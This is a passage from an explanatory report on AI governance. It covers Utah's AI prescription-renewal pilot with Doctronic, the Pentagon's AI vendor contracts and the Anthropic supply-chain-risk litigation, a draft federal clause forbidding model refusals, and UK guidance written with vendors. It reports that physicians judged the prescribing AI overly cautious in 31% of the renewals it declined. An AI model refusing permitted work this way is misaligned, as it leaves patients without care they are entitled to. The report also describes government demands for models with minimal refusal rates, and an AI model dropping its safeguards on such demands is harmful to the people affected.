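| Two | Next 1,000 | A physician checks every renewal afterwards. | 0.3% (0.24% for both phases together) |
| Three | Everyone after that | Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. | Depends on the number checked |

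The true error rate may be far below this limit, even close to zero. But an official who let the AI act alone after 250 clean cases could not rule out 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. This assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only four in five, the limit rises to 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 250 and that the company doesn't update the model.

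Phase Three gives much less protection than Phase Two. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 50 of them. If they find no serious errors in a month, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. If the AI made ten serious errors that month, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them fell in the sample. The evidence builds up over a year, but physicians would never have reviewed most of the wrong renewals.

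The agreement Doctronic signed with the state lists benchmarks for the AI but sets no score it must reach on any of them. Phase One measures the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The later phases add requests for a human, patient satisfaction and speed. None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, which Doctronic has to report separately. The office now tells the public that a tool ordinarily has to meet a numerical agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. In the October 2025 text, the only numerical condition for that move is the number of patients.

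The state has since tightened the first threshold. It now requires 250 prescriptions in each medication group before that group can move to Phase Two, and the office must still approve the move. This is a real improvement. The drug list has nine classes, and the class for drugs that prevent blood clots has only five entries. If ten of the first 250 prescriptions had been for these drugs and all ten had been clean, the group's error rate could still have been as high as about 26% (calculated with the full formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers). With 250 clean cases in the group, the limit is 1.2%, the same as for every other group.

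Public accounts of these thresholds differ from the signed agreement. The agreement sets the thresholds in patients, but the office described the old rule in prescriptions. Dinsmore described the threshold as 250 per drug class, but the agreement had a single total. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company will sample only 10% of cases in Phase Two, but the agreement requires a review of every case. Either the reporter simplified the plan or the parties changed it. Outsiders can see this difference only because the agreement was published.

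### The medical board asks the state to stop

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They feared the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight, and warned against letting financial motives override the duty to patients. The board also argued that it was best placed to assess the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026).

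The board also objected to the procedure. Its chair, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from news reports of the January launch (ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)). He recalled that they were "essentially told: 'Yes this is going on,'" and told that the board had no say in it. Yet Doctronic's proposal, which the state had signed three months before the launch, promised to share the results with the board and presented the pilot as a chance for members to learn and shape policy.

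The state refused the next day. The heads of its AI office and licensing division explained why in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They said a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed it before the launch and suggested many changes, many of which the state had adopted. The AI office also received detailed monthly reports and could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

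The two officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory. In a footnote, they objected that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of the state's open-meetings law. They invited the board to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists.

The state's main argument is sound for Phase One, in which a physician approves each renewal. The AI works much like an assistant who prepares the paperwork, so a suspension would have removed little risk. The argument doesn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which the AI acts before anyone checks. In July, the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. It is also unclear how much medical expertise shaped the decision to go ahead. Outside clinicians gave advice, but a panel of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme.

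Other groups, including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026) wrote on 13 May that the office has expertise in technology policy but "is not a medical licensing authority", and should defer to the board. It feared that busy doctors would start approving whatever the AI recommended. It also complained that the published evidence relied on simulations, company-authored papers and comparisons made in settings unlike the pilot.

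Public Citizen proposed five principles for AI in clinics: a clinician accountable for each decision, oversight with documented interventions, clear disclosure to patients, records adequate for an investigation, and coordination with federal regulators. The agreement already requires Doctronic to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state, but it falls short on records because of the exemption in section 16. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June, expressing concern and urging it to press for strong safeguards.

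### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the AI renews prescriptions without the patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but usually not the blood tests, diagnoses or doctor's notes that might give a reason to stop a drug. The office took up this objection in its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, which set out three options. Option A would have barred renewals unless Doctronic could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free video visit. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend both but let patients decline, and would record their reasons. Option C would have changed nothing.

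The office recommended Option B. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah's adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule would exclude many of them. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval or the full record. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine, which also causes harm. And the pilot would produce data on why people decline to share their records.

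The memorandum acknowledges the weak point in the comparison, which is that the AI can't talk to the patient face to face, as a pharmacist can, or examine them, as an emergency doctor can. The office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The case for Option B relies heavily on the claim that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is doubtful, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. In the same memorandum, the office names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list, and proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone. A full record would therefore help with more of these drugs than the recommendation implies.

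The office did demand other changes. In its terms of service, Doctronic claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. With these terms, the company tried to take away much of the right to sue that the agreement preserved for patients, and the office asked for their removal four months after the launch. The office also wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, taken off the list, and a set of questions about bleeding added before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots.

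Several of these demands have led to changes. The office now reports that flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, are no longer on the list. Participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms, and must either carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. The office doesn't mention the health-record condition or the questions about bleeding in its account of changes to the contract, but Doctronic may have adopted them without a formal amendment.

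Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said the courts have not decided whether Doctronic would bear the same responsibility for a mistake as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)).

### Results so far

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a case counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases and passed them to a physician, who considered the AI too cautious in 31% of those cases.

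Out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72. A first physician would have hesitated over six or seven of those, and about two would have satisfied neither that physician nor a second. The AI would have sent another nine or so requests to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent the second physician a sample of the approved cases, without showing the first physician's decision. The 97% figure also comes from a small sample.

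Still, about three months after the launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Using a published scale, Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the physicians as carrying at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". The office also admitted that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because most measures of them would come later. It had adjusted the scope of the data "by mutual agreement" with the company to put safety first. Putting safety first is defensible, but the agreement meant that the company helped decide what the state would learn and when.

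Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more drugs in response to the overly cautious decisions. This could spare patients needless delays, but it could also lead to more wrong approvals, which would not show up in the first 250 cases if the company made the change afterwards.

The agreement ran for 12 months, to October 2026, and the office stressed that continuing it would require a decision. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as running under a mitigation agreement, which suggests that the state extended it.

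### First prescriptions and a draft law

Utah has extended this approach to other companies. Legion Health's AI can renew prescriptions but must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state announced three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy.

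Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues first prescriptions. Adults with acne can get creams and other topical treatments through an app that analyses photos of their face. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the decisions daily, and after that physicians check a weekly sample (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026)). Even if the first stage turned up no serious errors, the true rate could still be up to 3%, more than twice Doctronic's limit. This looser standard is easier to defend for acne cream than for blood thinners, since mistakes with acne cream are usually less harmful.

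The state learned from the Doctronic dispute. Nolla worked with the medical board before its launch, and the board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the office. The October announcement included outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). New proposals will go to third-party evaluators approved by the office. These steps address the weakest part of the original agreement, its reliance on the company to check itself, though it matters who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish their findings.

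No state agreement can waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission for their own system. The FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

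On 24 November 2026 the office published draft language for a state law on clinical AI, written with state representative Dave Shallenberger. It is stricter than the Doctronic agreement in several ways. A review would count as meaningful only if a clinician evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached them, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, would not count. By that standard, neither Phase Two nor Phase Three of the Doctronic pilot includes meaningful review. If a system acts before a clinician's review, patients could sue whoever controls it, including its developer, as they would a healthcare provider.

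The draft bill would still allow AI to treat patients before a clinician checks its decision, but only under a regulatory mitigation agreement. If the legislature passes the bill, every company that wants to use AI this way will have to negotiate an agreement like Doctronic's, and the state will have to decide each time whether to start from the company's draft or its own.

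## US government contracts with AI companies and who sets the permitted uses

Utah published its agreement with Doctronic online, but the Pentagon released its contracts with four AI companies only after journalists sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, from September 2026, describes more than 400 released pages, many heavily redacted.

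The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed the original agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. Each is worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for logistics, intelligence, decision-making and "warfighting".

### Vendors as advisers

All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Google's agreement also has the company "inform" the Pentagon's AI strategy.

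The companies' engineers and policy experts will join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate crises. The companies will also forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Google will lead several seminars on "responsible AI".

Officials still write the strategy, so none of this is co-writing. But the stated purpose of the feedback clause is to ensure that AI "can be delivered and scaled", which assumes that the Pentagon should use more of it. If an office were unsure whether a chatbot should summarise intelligence reports at all, the vendor's feedback under the clause would cover how to make the chatbot work at scale. Someone else would have to argue for leaving the job to analysts.

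According to the contracts, the companies' risk forecasts should spare the Pentagon surprises because the companies have a "clear vision" of what is coming. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, the companies have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race.

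The Pentagon should ask a company what its next model can do, because the company learns this before anyone else, but it should also ask others. For Anthropic's models, at least, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run their own tests before approving each one, without the company's supervision. US procurement law also has rules for contractors whose other interests could bias their advice.

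### What the government blacked out

The parties later added new deliverables to the agreements. The government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 extended its agreement to classified networks. Under one readable clause, the company's engineers will work inside the military and can go to "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. Judging by its title, the section might establish who monitors the military's use of the model and who can stop it, but readers can't tell whether it gives those powers to OpenAI, the Pentagon or both. The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but this means little because the Pentagon has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

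Another part of the release led to a dispute over whether it was a contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract, labelled P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models". The document defines these as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

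OpenAI replied that the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon. The company said that it had rejected the wording, that the department had agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI.

It is unclear whether P00003 is the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one, but gave no date. The matching section of the February amendment has the same heading, but the government redacted its text. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

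According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed wording on how often the model should refuse, and the company struck it out. That fits the definition of co-writing, since the company shared the decision on text that governs its own product. In this case its influence would have preserved a safeguard. A vendor has some say over the permitted uses whenever they are in a negotiated contract, because it has to agree to the terms.

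### The dispute over two uses

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over rules on permitted uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

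In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on its AI model, Claude, and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put that wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two bans, one concerning autonomous weapons and the other surveillance of Americans. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft clauses by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data on Americans.

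On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

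Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI signs with limits of its own

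OpenAI signed its amendment on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract language that OpenAI published is weaker than this list. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then refers to existing law and policy. For example, it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a weapon, the clause doesn't prohibit the use.

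On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to their agreement that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, including by using personal data that the government buys commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, examined the new wording in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She noted that the ban opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves the Pentagon to interpret the ban, and that the word "intentionally" narrows it further. If an analyst asked the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer included profiles of 300 Americans, the Pentagon could say that it never intended to monitor them.

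OpenAI relies at least as much on technical controls. It runs the model on cloud servers, with filters that it controls and can update, and it assigns security-cleared staff to the project. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also by Tillipman, asks what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. The published text does not settle whether the promise of "all lawful purposes" or OpenAI's discretion over its filters would prevail.

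| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI signed, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Lawful uses, except two that the contract bans | All lawful uses, with limits mostly tied to existing law |
| Who first interprets the limits | The company could invoke its own bans. | The Pentagon |
| What the company can see | It has no direct view of the military's use. | It can check use with its own filters. |
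| What the company can block | Nothing, once it has delivered the model | Uses that its filters catch |

The Pentagon rejected firm wording that one vendor had no technical means to enforce, and accepted softer wording from another that may be able to block requests. Tillipman noted this irony at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to employees that this ability might not be very secure. He hoped that good models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

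OpenAI also announced that it would join a working group that the Pentagon planned to convene, with leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expects the group to be a forum for dialogue on AI capabilities, privacy and national security, and its announcement lists no powers for the group. Members who only discuss these topics would be advisers, but if they draft guidance on how the military uses AI, several vendors will be co-writing rules for their own products.

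Google and xAI also reached agreements for classified networks. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February that one company, which a source identified as xAI, had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification.

### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The rulings conflict, but they concern separate designations.

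| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on the Pentagon's national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the District of Columbia |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026, for Anthropic | 8 April 2026, for the government |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government |

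In California, Judge Rita Lin first ruled for Anthropic in March, pausing the government's plan to cut ties with the company. The Justice Department gave notice of an appeal a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

The appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital AI technology during a war. MeriTalk reported at the time that the designation stopped Pentagon contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

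Lin's final ruling on 27 August went further than her first. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not order its contractors to boycott Anthropic.

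Part of Lin's reasoning concerns a conflict of interest on the government's side. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The power to declare the other party a security threat gives a negotiator strong leverage, and therefore a reason to find a threat. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office the task, but Lin held that the regulation still applied.

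The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic showed, with uncontradicted evidence, that it cannot access a model after delivery. The government then argued that the company might sabotage a future version.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains and criticises the court's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Section 4713 covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as meaning to skilfully arrange or control, so the court considered only "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its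 Refusing to Agree* (2026) reported that the judges traced the designation to the contract terms Anthropic refused, whereas Lin had traced the designation in her case to the company's speech.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The law would then cover an openly negotiated licence as well as a hidden backdoor.

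Lin's ruling lifts the government-wide ban and the boycott, while the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

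If the September ruling stands, any vendor that insists on a usage limit, including Anthropic's competitors, may lose far more than the contract it is negotiating. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

### Whether a private company should limit the military

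*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as saying the lesson of the dispute was that nobody can put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company". The argument has substance, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, compares the situation to Lockheed Martin selling the military a fighter jet and then choosing which missions it may fly. He also asks readers to imagine a different government, in which a future president wants xAI's model to help process asylum claims and xAI refuses. People who welcome Anthropic's limits would probably object to xAI's refusal.

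Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, Tillipman wrote in Washington Technology. Procurement law doesn't support the broader claim that vendors may not impose any restrictions. How much they can restrict depends largely on how the agency buys the product.

| How the agency buys AI | Which terms apply first | How easily the agency can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy | The vendor must agree, and often wants more money. |
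| Add-on to an existing software licence | The terms of that licence | The agency has to reopen the whole deal. |
| Order from a government-wide schedule | Terms that the central purchasing agency negotiated | The ordering agency has little power to change them. |
| Fully negotiated procurement | Terms written for this contract | It has the most freedom, but the process is slow. |
| "Other transaction", used for prototypes | Whatever the two sides negotiate | It depends on bargaining power, since the usual procurement rules don't apply. |

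The $200 million agreements were "other transactions". The Pentagon was free to ask for permission to use Anthropic's technology for any lawful purpose, Anthropic was free to decline, and either could then have left the agreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Walking away was hard because Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, which it reached through a targeting platform made by Palantir, a data analytics company. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become very dependent on Claude during the campaign in Iran. If Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Toh and Mullins found in October that the military was apparently still struggling to remove it. A limit in one company's contract comes much closer to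 being military policy when no other company can do the job. A second supplier is the better remedy, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers.

Michael's strongest evidence is his account of one meeting, on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him there that officials would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its bans. If that is accurate, officials might have needed an executive's approval during a military operation. Most people would not want that, including many who share Anthropic's concerns. But the calls would have been for exceptions to two banned uses, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. A contract could avoid the problem by allowing no exceptions, or by naming a judge or senior official to grant them.

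### Whether a vendor's limits protect citizens

One argument for letting vendors restrict uses is that the law has gaps. An agency could buy location records, shopping histories and public posts on a million Americans from data brokers, and each purchase may be legal. Before AI, no agency had enough analysts to combine these records into a profile of each person, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would permit this profiling until a court or Congress intervened, while a vendor's ban would prohibit it immediately.

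Rozenshtein accepts this point, writing that existing surveillance law dates from long before AI could monitor millions of people at once. The weakness lies in enforcement, because Anthropic's ban was purely contractual and, according to Lin's order, the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. Earlier, one Axios source was confident that the company could tell whether the military complied, while another was sceptical.

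Even a vendor that discovers a breach can do little to stop it in time. Under a standard federal contract, Tillipman explains, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. In an "other transaction", it has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI can terminate its agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms, but by then the surveillance has taken place. Technical controls could prevent it, so Tillipman thinks OpenAI's filters may be the most meaningful protection on paper. But they are also the least certain protection, because in his January memo Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, which arguably covers filters as well as contract terms.

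A contract could also protect citizens by holding the government to current rules even if it later relaxes them. OpenAI says its agreement does this for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Tillipman found limited support for that claim in the published text. The text cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, 25 January 2023, but without the rest of the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether later changes to the directive would apply.

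Vendors' usage limits aren't very durable. OpenAI's terms banned military use until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban on weapons and surveillance in 2025, as The Intercept notes. A vendor that keeps its limits can lose the business because, according to Rozenshtein, the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else.

Anthropic's refusal had one visible effect on the rules. OpenAI added its language on surveillance and commercially bought data after a user boycott and an open letter backing Anthropic, signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Without a public dispute, the ban on surveillance through purchased data might not exist. Tillipman finds the episode less reassuring, because two parties rewrote the terms of military surveillance within days, under commercial pressure, and the public learned of it from a chief executive's post on social media.

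Both arguments are stronger as criticism than as a plan. Michael is right that a company has no mandate to make military policy, but his alternative leaves the Pentagon to interpret the limits on its own power. Anthropic can protect people only as long as it has something the Pentagon cannot get elsewhere. Tillipman and Rozenshtein both want Congress to make these decisions. A statute would bind every vendor and administration, and legislators would have to debate it in public.

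Contracts would still matter. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should use procurement to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements, because a contract can influence a system's design before anyone deploys it. This is compatible with Tillipman's view if the aims come from law. For instance, Congress could ban a form of surveillance, and the contract could require logs that let inspectors check for it.

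### A clause that the government drafted

The Pentagon's terms may spread to civilian agencies. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) noted that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules elsewhere because it buys more technology than any other part of the federal government. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, proposed its own contract clause for AI.

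This time the government wrote the first draft, and vendors could respond to it. MeriTalk describes the main terms:

- Agencies would receive an irrevocable licence for the length of the contract, and could integrate the AI into their systems for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".
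- It would have to be neutral and nonpartisan, and could not favour "ideological dogmas", a category in which the GSA includes diversity, equity and inclusion.
- The government could run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and ideological content.
- It could suspend a system that failed to meet the requirements. Vendors might have to pay the cost of removing one that broke the rules on bias.

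The right to run tests increases independence. The ban on refusals is more troublesome because it applies to trained behaviour as well as to contract terms. OpenAI's published hard rules, for example, apply regardless of a customer's instructions. If they count as "discretionary policies", the company would have to train a different model for the government, decline to sell, or promise behaviour that its product can't deliver.

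Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, said the draft clause would push vendors to remove safeguards and deter responsible companies from government work. Vendors also have some reason to oppose it, since few want to maintain a separate model for a single customer. But a vendor gains if its model refuses less and customers use it more, so companies can't be relied on to defend refusals. The clause is evidence that a rule officials write without a company's help isn't necessarily protective.

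Earlier federal rules left more to the vendors. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires language models to be truthful and neutral, but Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Users' complaints about a model also usually go to the vendor. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the major vendors already had contracts.

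Hickok also quotes the government's description of USAi, its shared platform for AI models, as having no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers". The GSA's clause would forbid vendors from refusing a lawful request because of their own policies. Unless agencies build their own guardrails, neither the vendor nor the government would block an official's request for something harmful but legal.

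## Official guidance that names AI suppliers as contributors

Few officials read a contract with an AI company. A civil servant deciding whether to paste a letter into a chatbot will instead look up general guidance, which covers many products and usually carries only the government's name. Suppliers may have helped write it, and readers can often learn this only from the acknowledgements.

The British government has published two versions of its AI guidance for civil servants and two versions of its safety rules for AI in English schools. Companies that sell AI contributed to both the guidance and the rules. Comparing the versions shows where the text became stricter or looser.

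### The companies behind the British guidance

The UK Government's *Generative AI Framework for HMG* (2024) is for civil servants who use or build tools like ChatGPT. Its acknowledgements list "industry leaders and expert contributions" from Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Google and the consultancy BCG. The UK Government (2025) replaced it with the AI Playbook, which covers all kinds of AI and lists the same companies in its acknowledgements, except BCG.

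The school rules first appeared as the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), a set of "product safety expectations" for companies that sell to schools. That document acknowledges no contributors, but the department's press release *Education Secretary outlines plans to modernise education sector* names Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Amazon Web Services (AWS) among the firms that "helped develop" the expectations.

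| Company | Framework, 2024 | Playbook, 2025 | School expectations, 2025 | Signs that it sells AI to the public sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Framework assumes that departments can reach AI models through their AWS accounts. |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, through Google accounts. Its Workspace for Education also has AI features. |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, through Microsoft accounts. The government was also testing its Copilot assistant in 2024. |
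| IBM | Yes | Yes | No mention | The Playbook gives its watsonx.ai platform as an option, which does not prove a sale. |
| BCG | Yes | No mention | No mention | None in these documents |
| Adobe | No mention | No mention | Yes | None in these documents |

None of the documents explains what any company contributed. Amazon might have checked a paragraph on cloud security or drafted the chapter. "Helped develop" suggests more than a few comments, but it is public-relations language and may be imprecise. These are possible cases of co-writing, but the credits alone can't confirm it.

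The companies were a small part of a long list in the Playbook, which also credits more than a dozen departments, several universities and the data protection regulator. Neither list includes a trade union or a civil-liberties group, although the Playbook advises departments to consult civil society about their own AI projects.

Two smaller companies announced their own involvement. Vidal (2025), in *UK's Generative AI*, wrote that his employer, the education company Avallain, was invited to consultations on the school expectations. Teachmate (2025), which sells an AI platform for teachers, reported that it had helped review them. It called them "proportionate to the risks" and said they did not stifle the development of useful tools. Its chief executive joined two ministers in officially supporting the expectations, so the department gained a public endorsement from companies that would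 have to follow its rules.

### Ministers cite the guidance when MPs ask about a product

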